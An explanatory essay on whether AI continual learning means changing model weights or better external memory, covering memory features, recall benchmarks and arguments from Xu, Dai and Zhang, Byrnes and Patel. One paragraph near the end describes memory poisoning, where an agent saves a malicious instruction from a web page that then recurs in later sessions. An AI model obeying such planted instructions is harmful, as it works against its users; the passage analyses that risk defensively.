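# How to tell continual learning in AI systems from better external memory

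## Where an AI system can keep what it has experienced

Continual learning is a system's ability to improve from experience over time without losing the useful things it could already do. In artificial intelligence, the term now covers two arrangements. A developer can train a model further on records of its past work, which changes the model. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged and have the software around it save notes, which the model receives as text when they seem relevant. Most assistants built on large language models (programs trained to continue text) work the second way. Users can't easily tell the two apart, because with either one they can correct the assistant on Monday and get a better answer on Tuesday.

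Researchers disagree about whether saved notes count as learning. The disagreement and the tests relevant to it depend on where the system stores its experience, and a language-model system has only a few places to store it.

### The parts of the system

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, so an answer depends on both the function and the context. The function depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed after deployment. A model uses its weights when it names Paris as the capital of France without a reference text. The context is the text that the model receives for one run, such as a price list that a user pastes in with a question about the total cost. The prices affect the answer but do not change the weights.

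A model can also do a task better because its context contains examples or rules for it. Researchers call this in-context learning. A model shown three customer letters in a firm's house style will usually write a fourth in that style, again without any change to its weights.

A context has a size limit and lasts no longer than the work it is used for. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, starts with a new context. For anything from an earlier session to affect the new one, other software has to put it back into the context.

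That software is the harness, the program around a model that runs its tools and manages its memory store and context. Claude Code, for example, opens files, runs commands and passes the results to a Claude model. The term is new, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) presents its account of it as a synthesis of current practice rather than a closed definition. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, in which a harness is a context-management system that should supply, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. That standard is demanding, but it rightly emphasizes context, because a harness can affect what a model with fixed weights writes only by changing what goes into the context.

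A memory store is the collection of notes, past cases, skills or files that the harness keeps outside the weights between sessions. Entries can be code as well as prose. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Voyager, a system in which an agent writes working code as it explores its environment and saves it in a library for reuse. Retrieval means picking entries from the store and placing them in the context, as when a harness loads a file on refunds because a customer has asked for a refund.

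Developers were already using retrieval to connect models to manuals and encyclopedias before they used it for agent memory. This earlier use is called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that classical retrieval-augmented generation searches a static body of documents, whereas an agent's memory keeps taking in the results of the agent's own actions. They acknowledge that the boundary has blurred, and the two often share the same search methods.

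An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights that a developer can add to a model or remove. A firm might train one adapter on its legal correspondence and another on its support tickets, then add whichever one suits the task to the same model.

### How a note gets from one session to the next

Suppose a user tells a support assistant that the customer Acme Corp prefers replies by email. This example comes from Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature that developers can build into their applications.

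At first the preference exists only in the context of the current session, and it must be written down to be kept. With Anthropic's tool, the model does this as it works by requesting to create or edit a file. The model cannot access the file directly; the developer's application carries out the request on storage the developer controls. With *Memories*, a feature of OpenAI's programming assistant Codex, the harness waits until a conversation has been idle long enough, then saves the useful parts to local files in the background. It skips short sessions and redacts secrets. Users can assign separate models to extract the notes and to merge them, so the model that writes a note need not be the one that later reads it.

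The store then needs upkeep. Hu and colleagues distinguish memory formation, in which the system extracts what is worth keeping from the raw record, from memory evolution, in which it merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and removes entries of little use.

Later, a new session opens with a ticket from Acme. Nothing in the new context mentions email, but Anthropic's interface automatically adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else. The model requests a listing, and the application returns the file names. The model then requests the file that looks relevant, and the application returns its text. With both the note and the ticket in its context, the model drafts an email.

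None of the model's weights changed during this sequence. If the user had typed the same sentence above the ticket by hand, the model would have had the same information in much the same form. And if the developer had switched to a different model between the two sessions, the new model could have read the file just as well.

The loop can break at any of these steps. The model may never write the note; Claude Code, for example, does not save something in every session. A saved note may not be loaded, because Claude Code reads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever comes first, at the start of a conversation and opens the detailed files only on demand. A loaded note may still have no effect, as Anthropic describes these files as context for the model, not as enforced settings. So when an assistant repeats a mistake that a user has already corrected, the answer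 alone does not show whether the fault lay in writing, storing, retrieving or reading the note.

### One rule for every kind of update

Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of repeated professional work, give a formula that covers the note about Acme and a full retraining alike:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is the state the system keeps outside them, and e is the experience available at that point, which can include records of actions and their results, training examples, feedback, and rewards. U is whatever procedure turns the old weights and state into the new ones. The subscript n counts updates, not tasks, because a system may update itself several times during one task.

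For a model with frozen weights the rule reduces to

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

θ is the same on both sides, so such a system can carry improvement from one session to the next only through s. In the Acme case, e is the conversation, U is the model's request plus the application saving the file, and s grows by one line.

The table applies the rule to four ways of keeping the same conversation.

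| What the developer does | Weights (θ) | State outside the weights (s) | What has to happen before the model can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole history in the context | Unchanged | Grows by the full transcript | The harness loads the transcript into every run |
| Saves a note for retrieval | Unchanged | Gains an entry | The harness or the model finds the entry and loads it |
| Trains an adapter on the experience | Original weights unchanged, adapter weights new | May hold the training examples | The harness attaches the adapter |
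| Retrains the model's weights | Changed | May hold the training examples | Nothing further |

Keeping the whole history, seemingly the plainest of the four options, updates s only when the harness carries the transcript, or something made from it, into later runs. In-context learning by itself updates neither θ nor s. A model may pick up a pattern halfway through a run and use it well until the end, but if the harness then discards the context, the system is back where it started. The history also can't grow indefinitely. Hou and colleagues point to a hard limit, the maximum context length, and a softer one, since models attend unevenly to different parts of a very long text. Harnesses often respond by compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. Hou and colleagues warn that outside text-centred work such as programming, compaction can silently undo a hard-won improvement because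 the summary leaves out the reason for it.

Writing a note for later retrieval takes few resources, and a person can open the note and correct it, but the system can use it only when a lookup succeeds. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, weights take the most resources to write to of any storage place and give the most stable recall.

Adapters do not clearly fit either category that Zhao and colleagues use in their examples of agents, where θ stands for the weights of the underlying model and s for memories, skills and control state outside it. Hou and colleagues count adapters among the parameters, "inside or attached to the model". This seems the better choice, because training produces an adapter, no one can read it as text, and it acts directly on the model's computation without taking up room in the context. As with a note, however, a developer can remove an adapter and recover the original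 model.

What an adapter can hold depends heavily on how it is trained. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports two attempts. In one, the researchers trained facts into the weights with the same simple objective they had used to adapt models to a document. The model learned the format of the facts but lost its ability to reason, whether they trained it a little or a lot. In the other, they took a conclusion the model had reached and trained an adapter to behave accordingly. The model then did as well as it did with the conclusion in its context, and it could still reason. A better method for training in facts may exist, but these results count against the assumption that changing the weights automatically stores experience in a useful form.

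*SIA* (2026) describes a system that could both retrain a model's weights and edit its harness, and the results suggest that θ and s are not interchangeable in practice. On a legal task with 191 classes of criminal charge, training made the model better at distinguishing similar charges, such as different kinds of theft, with no hint in the prompt. On a task of writing fast code for a particular graphics chip, the retrained model settled on design patterns that the original model had never produced under any version of the harness. The gains were specific to each task and came from training against an automatic check of the answers, so they are weak evidence about work where no such check exists. The results also don't rule out that a note could have conveyed the design patterns.

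*SIA* calls knowledge of this kind internalized, a useful word for whatever remains available to the model when the notes or documents it came from are withheld. Systems can also move experience from one row of the table to another. SKILL0, another system in Hou and colleagues' survey, first builds a library of skills outside the model and then trains selected skills into the weights. Turning stored experience into a lasting change in weights or adapters is called consolidation.

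A few designs fit more than one column. MemoryLLM leaves the underlying model fixed but adds a pool of internal memory vectors that it rewrites during use. Hou and colleagues classify the pool as parameters. Hu and colleagues have a separate category, latent memory, for experience that persists in a model's internal states. For such systems, whether the weights changed depends on which numbers count as weights.

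### Two histories behind one term

Earlier research on continual learning covered only the bottom half of the table. It dealt with neural networks that train on one task after another, usually with little or no access to the earlier data. Hou and colleagues identify three assumptions that this research seldom stated: learning happens in a training stage before deployment, its results are stored in the weights, and gradient-based optimization (repeated small adjustments that reduce the error) produces those results.

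Researchers in that field feared catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. The classic demonstration dates from 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. French (1999) describes the experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first learned 17 sums involving the number one, then trained on 17 sums involving the number two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. In the comparable experiments with people that French cites, the old material faded gradually.

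This happens because such a network stores every sum in the same set of weights. Training on the twos changes those weights to fit the twos, and nothing in the procedure protects what was learned about the ones. French stresses that sharing weights also lets a network generalize to new inputs, so giving each fact its own weights would weaken that ability. Researchers use the term "stability–plasticity problem" for the general difficulty of learning new material without losing what was learned before. The problem has persisted as networks have grown, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes modern deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn continually.

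In the 1990s researchers added a second aim, that earlier learning should make later learning easier. Around 2016 and 2017 they brought both aims to deep networks. They mixed old examples into the new training, penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or added new capacity for each task. Later methods froze the main network and trained small sets of additional parameters.

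The newer meaning came from people building agents. According to Zhao and colleagues, starting in 2023, agent methods saved reusable skills and lessons from feedback and used them in later attempts, without changing the model's weights. Their definition of continual learning for agents therefore includes updates to θ, to s, or to both.

The older definition also allowed for s, but only as an aid to the next round of weight training. It held stored training examples, or estimates of which weights mattered most. In the newer systems, s holds the knowledge itself. An assistant that saves a note about Acme and changes nothing else is therefore a continual learner by the agent builders' definition, though by the older one it hasn't learned anything. It also can't suffer the failure of 1989, because no new training changes its weights.

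## Why memory products look as if they learn

An assistant's answers may improve because it read a saved note, was asked almost the same question again, or started running on a newer model. These causes can look alike in the answers. Researchers disagree about whether the note counts as learning. The newer model doesn't count under either the older or the newer definition, because the assistant didn't gain the upgrade from its own experience.

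### How the mistake arises

A stored fact often looks like a skill. Mem0, a company that sells memory software to developers, gives the example of a traveller who writes "I prefer aisle seats". The software saves this as a fact about the user, and at the next booking the assistant picks an aisle seat without being told. The assistant seems to have become a better travel agent, but it has only gained one fact about one customer and is no better at comparing fares or noticing that a connection is too tight.

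This is harder to notice when the stored fact lets the model use knowledge it already had. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping checklist. With memory, it names the diver's camera, housing and flashes, recommends a particular trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both types of flash. Memory supplied only the facts about the diver, and ChatGPT's knowledge of triggers came from the model and the web pages it cited, even though the second answer reads as if ChatGPT had come to specialize in underwater photography. Someone else who typed the same details into a new account would presumably get much the same advice.

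Memory products can also appear to learn when a task recurs almost unchanged. Suppose an assistant spends an hour working out that a firm's payroll file fails at the bank because it has commas where the bank expects semicolons, and saves the fix. Next month the same failure takes it one minute. The time saved is real, and a chart of time per task would show a steep learning curve, but the assistant only had to find the old answer. If the third month's file fails because of a date format, the note about semicolons won't help. A broader note ("compare the file with the bank's specification first") might have helped in both months. Notes may therefore be useful beyond repeated tasks, but those tasks can't show whether an assistant has picked up anything broader.

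Retries can also make a system look as if it learns. A programming assistant writes a function, runs a test, reads the error message and writes a version that passes. If a researcher scores both attempts, the system appears to improve with experience, but the feedback was about that very task and may have given away much of the answer. On a yes-or-no question, any system that is told it was wrong can get the answer right next time without knowing anything about the subject. Reflexion, an agent method from 2023, saves the model's written criticisms of its own attempts for later use. The Reflexion paper calls this "verbal reinforcement learning", but *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) points out that the model's weights never change. Even someone who counts written criticism as learning should want to see it help on a different task.

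The company may also upgrade the model. A user who has built up notes since January may get better answers in June because of an upgrade, but credit six months of working together. A new customer with no notes would see much of the same improvement. Letta, which builds agents with memory, argues that agents able to carry their memories from one generation of models to the next will outlast any single model. That is a good reason to keep notes as text, but if the model is upgraded during the year, the agent's performance over that year reflects both its notes and the upgrades. Comparing the agent with a stateless run of the same model helps separate the two effects.

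Memory products also improve when engineers redesign them. According to OpenAI figures reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. OpenAI was comparing two designs of its memory system, so the gain came from the redesign. The figures don't measure whether a user's assistant improves with use.

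Finally, the word "learn" covers both picking up a fact, such as that a guest is vegetarian, and getting better at a skill, such as cooking. OpenAI's claim that memory helps ChatGPT "learn your preferences, projects, and constraints" is true in the first sense. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* is vaguer, saying that memory makes Claude a collaborator that "builds understanding over time". Mem0 went further in its older documentation, calling its product "self-improving" and claiming that it "learns and evolves with each interaction". Letta promises systems that can "actually learn and adapt over time", then explains on the same page that a language model's memory consists solely of what is in its context window. These descriptions need not be dishonest, but a buyer who wants to know whether an assistant will get better at a job needs the description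 of the mechanism, which these companies also publish.

### What the features do

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that gathers useful details from past chats without being asked. The 2026 version also updates these details, so after the trip "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can also draw on a user's files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT looks for such material when it is likely to improve a response, and users can correct or delete what it remembers.

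OpenAI judges this system on whether it carries facts forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. These are sensible aims for a memory feature, but ChatGPT could meet all of them without becoming more skilled at anything.

Codex has a simpler memory feature, which OpenAI leaves off by default and calls "a helpful local recall layer". OpenAI advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in their own documentation. Separate settings control whether Codex writes new memories and whether it adds existing ones to later sessions. Another feature, described in OpenAI's *Chronicle*, builds the same kind of memory files from what is on the user's screen.

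Claude saves its memory as a set of topics while the user chats, and can also search old conversations by retrieval-augmented generation. If a user edits a topic, the change applies to every conversation from then on. Anthropic offers an experimental way to move memories between Claude and other companies' assistants. This is good evidence that the memories are stored outside Claude's weights, since a competitor's model could not use them if they existed only there.

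Claude Code automatically writes four kinds of notes: the user's role and preferences, corrections and approved approaches, ongoing work, and where to find outside information. The corrections are the most like lessons, and Anthropic writes that the feature lets Claude "learn from your corrections", but they are still stored as notes in text files.

Mem0 performs the same steps of extracting, storing and retrieving notes for other developers' applications. By default it only adds to its store, so if a user reports moving from Austin to Seattle, Mem0 can add the new fact and leave the old one unchanged. To correct the record, the application must explicitly update or delete the old fact.

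None of these companies describes its memory feature as changing the model's weights. OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that the weights stay fixed, and it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. It excludes business and education accounts by default. This training would affect a model that many people use, and a user can opt out of it separately from memory, so it is a poor explanation for an assistant that recalls on Tuesday what the same user told it on Monday.

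In June 2026, Letta proposed training "memory models" for agents that learn from experience. The training would make a model better at creating and managing notes, but the experience would still be stored as text.

### What recall benchmarks measure

The best-known memory benchmarks mostly reward systems for finding the right passage, so published scores may not show whether a system learns any more reliably than product language does.

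LoCoMo is the benchmark that vendors cite most readily. According to Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), each sample is a series of dated, AI-written conversations between two fictional speakers, and the system answers questions about the speakers or about facts they mentioned. One question is how a speaker called Calvin stays motivated when he faces setbacks, and the answer is in the conversations. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, put the conversations at about 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), too short to challenge current models.

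LongMemEval is a larger test of much the same thing. It has 500 questions about synthetic conversations, with histories of 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens that a tester can feed to the system one session at a time. Some questions need information from several sessions, but Hu, Wang and McAuley found that they could recast most of the tasks as single-retrieval problems.

Letta tested how well an agent could answer questions using only a searchable file. It put the LoCoMo conversations in an ordinary file and gave the agent tools to search it. The agent had to search first, could reword its query and search again as often as it liked, and then had to answer. Running on GPT-4o mini, a small model, it scored 74.0%. Mem0 had reported 68.5% for the best version of its specialized memory product. Letta competes with Mem0 and was disputing its figures at the time, so the ranking deserves some caution.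 Even so, the agent did well by searching a file, and nobody would say the file had learned anything.

Scores have since risen. In Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), a new method of handling memories raises the company's product from 71.4 to 92.5 on LoCoMo and from 67.8 to 94.4 on LongMemEval. Mem0 ran its tests on one set of models and allowed a single search per question, so the improvement came from better storage and search. Microsoft's *Memora* reports the best results yet on both benchmarks. Its improvement also comes from how the system organizes memories, because it separates what it stores from the short cues it uses to find it.

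Xu, Dai and Zhang object to this. They write that a system with a "better-organized filing cabinet" can score almost perfectly on recall benchmarks without any genuine learning. This is part of their wider argument that stored text is a memo and not memory, but one can accept the point about benchmarks without accepting the rest. In LoCoMo the system never practises a task, so its score can't show whether practice helps. A system could improve with practice and still score low, just as a negotiator may improve greatly over a year and still be unable to say what a client told her in March.

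Recall is still useful. A user who doesn't have to describe the same camera in every conversation saves time, and even Xu and colleagues call external storage "the right choice to ship", because people can inspect it and undo it. But they go too far in saying that the field has no way to detect a system that stores information well and learns nothing, since some newer benchmarks at least try to do so.

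### Benchmarks that ask for more than recall

Hu, Wang and McAuley built MemoryAgentBench to test four abilities: accurate retrieval, understanding very long texts, selective forgetting and "test-time learning". Selective forgetting means preferring a newer fact to the older one it contradicts. They define test-time learning as picking up new behaviour or skills during deployment without further training.

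Most of the test-time learning tasks involve sorting sentences into categories, though one task has the system read thousands of turns of conversation about films and recommend twenty films. In one of the sorting tasks, the system reads bank customers' messages, each labelled with one of 77 purposes, and then labels new messages. The new messages are not in the history, so the system can't simply repeat a stored answer, but it may not need to do much more. If the history contains "my card hasn't arrived" with its label, a system can label "still waiting for my card" by finding the most similar old message and copying its label.

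In the paper's published reviews from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, one reviewer calls the name test-time learning "a bit of a misnomer", since the task is just learning from a long context. The area chair, who recommended a weak acceptance, lists as a weakness that this part is "more about retrieval from long histories than genuine online learning". The chair also worries that it favours models that can hold the whole history in their context over systems that retrieve pieces of it.

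Hu, Wang and McAuley replied that the system must work out patterns from the examples and apply them to new inputs, which is more than fetching a fact. They added experiments in which models did significantly worse without the examples. Those results show that the models didn't already know all the labels, but they don't distinguish a system that has grasped a category from one that copies the nearest match. The researchers conceded that a full test would alternate between updating memory, retrieving from it and receiving feedback. They had simplified this to one phase of reading examples and one of answering, because a live loop adds noise and makes it hard to tell failures of memory from failures of reasoning. The tasks therefore test less than their name suggests, though they require more than LoCoMo's.

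*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what a buyer would want to know. It separates facts from procedural memory, its term for knowledge of how to carry out a task, including what went well or badly last time. The researchers collected 11 existing sets of tasks, among them legal, academic and creative-writing work in two languages, and used a language model to play the user. This simulated user criticizes an answer in words, clicks "like" or "dislike", or copies the text. It gives feedback on four-fifths of the tasks, and the researchers score each system on the remaining fifth, so a system can't do well just by retrying a question after being told what was wrong with its answer.

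Ai and colleagues compared three specialized memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, with plain retrieval, which searches all the task material and feedback. Systems with memory mostly beat the same model without it, so stored feedback helped on new tasks. But none of the specialized systems consistently beat plain retrieval, and the model without memory did best on tasks with a short prompt and a long answer.

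On the LoCoMo questions alone, which test recall, the specialized systems beat a plain keyword search, but they did not reliably beat it when the task required using feedback. This is the best evidence here that a recall score is a poor guide to whether a system can use feedback. Ai and colleagues suggest that Mem0 and MemoryOS struggle with feedback because they store everything they receive as facts, including a user's complaint about how the system did a task.

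These results have limits. The main tests used a small model with 8 billion parameters, and the memory products have changed since then. Mem0's new method, for example, dates from April 2026. The feedback was simulated, although human annotators had difficulty telling it from feedback written by people. In the main tests, the feedback was also on answers the model had produced in advance without a memory system, so every system studied the same record instead of its own mistakes. Having each system answer and receive feedback live would have taken days or weeks with the slowest products.

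Other developers are also building tests of improvement. Letta's FrontierMemory benchmark of October 2026, for example, measures how agents improve with memory. Such tests can detect a product that stores information without improving, but they can't determine whether an improvement is kept in external memory or in the model's weights. A system could do well on MemoryBench by retrieving the right criticism at the right moment or by training its weights on that criticism.

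## The view that learning must change the model itself

Some researchers would say that an assistant has learned from old criticism if it was trained on it, but not if it only looks it up. They agree that notes help, and most would keep them, but they object that an agent with fixed weights is the same agent after a year of work as on its first day, except that it has more notes to read.

### Memos and memory

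Xu, Dai and Zhang make this case most fully. They compare an agent's store to a memo or a diary. Someone who opens last year's diary can act on what it says, but has to open it again each time, and owning it doesn't make anyone a better reader. They express the frozen state of such an agent in one line:

θₜ = θ₀

When an agent only saves notes outside the model, the model's weights stay the same from session to session while the notes grow. Any ability the agent seems to have gained lasts only as long as it is given those notes, so a tester can remove the ability by withholding them.

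Xu and colleagues accept that a frozen model can reason abstractly about its notes, and that a rule written in plain language may work perfectly on new cases, so their claim doesn't depend on models reading their notes poorly. Some theorists have found that in-context learning can, in simplified models, work like a series of small training steps. Xu and colleagues answer that these steps have no effect once the examples are gone.

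They also don't insist that the main weights change. If a retrieval system adjusts its own search policy from experience, they count that as lasting learning, even though the model that writes the answers stays fixed. This makes their boundary less clear than the formula suggests, because a search policy also sits outside the model and is useless without a store to search.

This description of how such agents work is correct. Whether "learning" should refer only to changes in the model's parameters, θ, is a matter of definition, and someone content with an agent that works well from its notes has no reason to accept the narrower meaning. Xu and colleagues therefore add a claim about performance: an agent that only collects notes remains a well-organized novice.

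The comparison with novices comes from a 1981 study of expertise, in which the psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked people to sort physics problems into groups. Beginners grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with a ramp, while experts grouped problems that the same law would solve. Retrieval resembles the beginners' method when it picks notes because their wording is close to that of the new task. But both groups kept their knowledge in their brains and differed in how they had organized it. An agent could also file a note under "conservation of energy" instead of "ramp", so the study supports improving the notes as much as it supports training the weights.

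Xu and colleagues rely more heavily on complementary learning systems theory, which explains why the brain has two ways of storing experience. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex adjusts its connections gradually. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly, who set out the theory in 1995, argued that a brain needs both. A network that keeps many memories in the same connections can't absorb a new one quickly without damaging the others, as happened when the 1989 adding network moved on to the twos. The hippocampus holds the new memory and replays it, so that the neocortex can learn it slowly, mixed with older material.

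According to Xu and colleagues, today's agents have the fast half but lack the slow one. Transformer reverses this, saying that language models lack anything like a hippocampus. The two accounts are compatible because the first describes a model with a memory store and the second describes a model alone. In both, the missing part is the transfer from one store to the other. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories and can follow a conversation but can't form new memories, so they rely on diaries and whiteboards. If anything, the comparison understates the software's limitation, because many such patients can still improve at a physical skill with practice.

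The theory gives a good reason to want a second, slower system, but not to deny that the first one is memory. People remember this morning's breakfast with the help of the hippocampus, and neuroscientists call that memory. The brain's solution also doesn't have to be the only one. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that engineers built aircraft without flapping wings. Large contexts with good retrieval might likewise achieve continual learning without copying the brain.

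Xu and colleagues also make a security argument against external memory. If an agent saves a malicious instruction from a web page, the instruction can return in every later session. In their simple model, an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving such an instruction at each contact with outside material has a 63% chance of having saved at least one after a thousand contacts, if nobody checks or deletes anything. But they concede that training on poisoned notes could do wider damage and be harder to undo, so the argument doesn't show that storing what an agent learns in its weights is safer.

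They recommend that the agent keep recent, changing and personal information in notes, while a separate process consolidates selected experience into the model, preferably through adapters that a developer can switch off. They admit that nobody has yet made such updating reliable for the largest models.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Xu and colleagues offer a theorem about knowledge that comes in combinations to show that notes alone can fall short. Suppose a retailer has 50 discounts, which make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and a house rule sets the price when two discounts apply to the same order. One system stores worked examples and retrieves them for a model with fixed weights, while another trains on the same examples. The theorem concerns how many examples each system needs to price, say, 90% of the pairs correctly.

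For the retrieval system, Xu and colleagues assume that it always gets a stored pair right, which is generous given how often a lookup can fail. On a pair it hasn't stored, they assume that its accuracy never exceeds some ceiling a, which is below 1. The ceiling covers everything the frozen model can do with its context, including working out the rule from the examples it retrieves. If the system has stored n different pairs out of N, its overall accuracy is at most

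[n + (N − n) × a] / N

and to reach a target T it needs

n ≥ N × (T − a) / (1 − a)

With a ceiling of 0.6 and a target of 0.9, the fraction is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, so the system has to store 919 of the 1,225 pairs. If orders come in at random, with repeats, it would see about 1,700 before collecting that many different pairs. With 100 discounts it would need 3,713 pairs, roughly four times as many, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of discounts.

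The system that trains its weights gets another set of assumptions. The true rule has to belong to a family of candidate rules available to the learner. That family has a limited complexity d, a measure of how many different patterns it can fit. The examples have to be independent random draws, and the training procedure has to be able to pick out a rule that fits them. Standard learning theory then says that a sufficient number of examples is of the order of

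(d log(1/ε) + log(1/β)) / ε

where ε is the error the target allows, here 0.1, and β is the accepted risk that training misses the target. The number of discounts doesn't appear in this expression. If d stays the same as the retailer adds discounts, the trained system needs no more examples than before, while the retrieval system needs ever more. The formula leaves out a constant, however, so nobody can work out from it a figure to set beside the 919.

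Xu and colleagues give an example in which the advantage is as large as possible. The rule is to multiply two numbers, add a secret constant, and keep the remainder after dividing by a prime. If the prime is 101 and the numbers 7 and 9 give 83, the constant must be 20, because 7 × 9 is 63. The learner can then answer for every pair.

The learner succeeds in one step only because every rule in its family of candidates has this form. A frozen model with the same description in its context could do the same subtraction, or write a line of code to do it. A neural network that starts without the description has to find the rule among a vast range of others, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find it quickly. If the retailer had instead set each of the 1,225 prices arbitrarily, the family would have to include every possible price list. Then d would be about as large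 as the number of pairs, and training would have no such advantage over storing the prices.

The ceiling matters even more. The table keeps the 1,225 pairs and the 90% target and changes only the ceiling.

| Highest accuracy on pairs not stored | Pairs the retrieval system must store |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,103 |
| 60% | 919 |
| 80% | 613 |
| 89% | 112 |
| 90% or more | None |

A model that can work out most of the house rule from examples in its context needs few stored pairs, and one that can work out nine-tenths of the answers needs none. The theorem also assumes that the ceiling stays the same however many examples the store contains. Xu and colleagues agree that an agent would break this assumption if it studied its first hundred orders and wrote down the rule.

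The abstract of the paper's first version was less careful, claiming a provable ceiling on new combinations that no increase in context size or retrieval quality could overcome. The revised version says that longer contexts, better prompts and better retrieval can all raise the ceiling, and that the theorem doesn't apply once the ceiling reaches the target. It also corrects an earlier derivation of the ceiling from information theory, which works only under special conditions. In other cases, researchers have to measure how well the frozen system performs.

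Xu and colleagues report no such measurement on a leading model with equal computing power for both systems. They say their view would be refuted if, in some field, a frozen system with notes consistently matched a trainable one on new combinations, given the same experience and resources. They propose a benchmark to test this, Compositional Generalization over Time. Until someone measures the ceiling, we can use the theorem to work out how much a low ceiling would limit a frozen agent, but not which kinds of work have a low ceiling.

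### A new science in a textbook

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has given a reason to expect a low ceiling in at least some fields. He imagines a language model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text with every trace of it removed. The model is then given one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further.

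His reason is that a language model processes its context through a fixed stack of layers for each token it writes, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Byrnes thinks that a model new to all three would run out of layers before it reached eigenvectors. It would start the next token with the same weights, and so understand the textbook no better than before.

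A human student with the same books would also be lost on the first day. After some weeks, she would begin to understand sentences that had been gibberish, because her brain had changed as she worked. Her notes would account for only a small part of her progress. Byrnes says that if she could send them back to herself on the first day, they wouldn't help much, and she would still need weeks of study.

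The best reply in the discussion that followed was that a model can write while it thinks. Written reasoning takes a result from the model's last layers and feeds it back into the first. A model that half understands matrices can write a plain explanation, which later passes can take in at once and build on. Training could reward a model for writing explanations that suit it, and for trying another when one fails. Byrnes answered that such text would just be more textbook material, and that existing textbooks presumably contain plain explanations already. His critic agreed that present models are bad at this kind of learning, and that Byrnes would be right if no possible text could explain the subject to such a model within one pass, but they disagreed about whether such a text could exist.

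I would not expect that question to yield to argument alone.

A model might expand each definition in writing, one small step at a time, and reach correct answers without ever processing the whole subject in a single pass. Byrnes would call that following a procedure without understanding it, as a person could do by working through a computer program by hand. But if the model kept answering new questions correctly, his prediction would have failed.

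Another reply is that the prediction is right but applies narrowly, because most useful work, including much AI research, relies on concepts already in the models' training data. An agent learning a firm's expense rules already knows the underlying concepts, unlike a reader who has never heard of a matrix. Byrnes's own everyday example is a private codebase full of unfamiliar, interlocking parts, where he says models are more likely to fail. This could plausibly be a case with a low ceiling, although a model can also fail there because nobody gave it the right files.

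Byrnes also doubts that a frozen model could learn how to learn by studying records of another program's progress. He argues that millions of weight changes build on one another, and that the only practical way to find out their result is to make them. One commenter offered a published system as a counterexample. Byrnes asked whether it had ever beaten the best performance in the records it was trained on. The commenter withdrew the graph that had seemed to show that it had, but still saw some promise in related work.

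Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a loosely similar experiment, in which Google researchers had models learn two rarely written languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in the context. With ordinary in-context learning, the models largely forgot Manchu after learning Kalamang. When the researchers added blocks of weights that update during use, the version with three levels of these blocks scored nearly as well as it did when learning one language alone. This result supports changing weights as a way to retain what a model has read. It is weaker evidence about understanding, since the models were small and learning a new language doesn't require the many new concepts, each building on earlier ones, that Byrnes has in mind.

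### Six months on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, reached a similar view after trying to use models in his own work. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and his main complaint was that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, but all he could do with a model was rewrite its instructions.

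He compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student taught this way will ever play well, however good the notes become.

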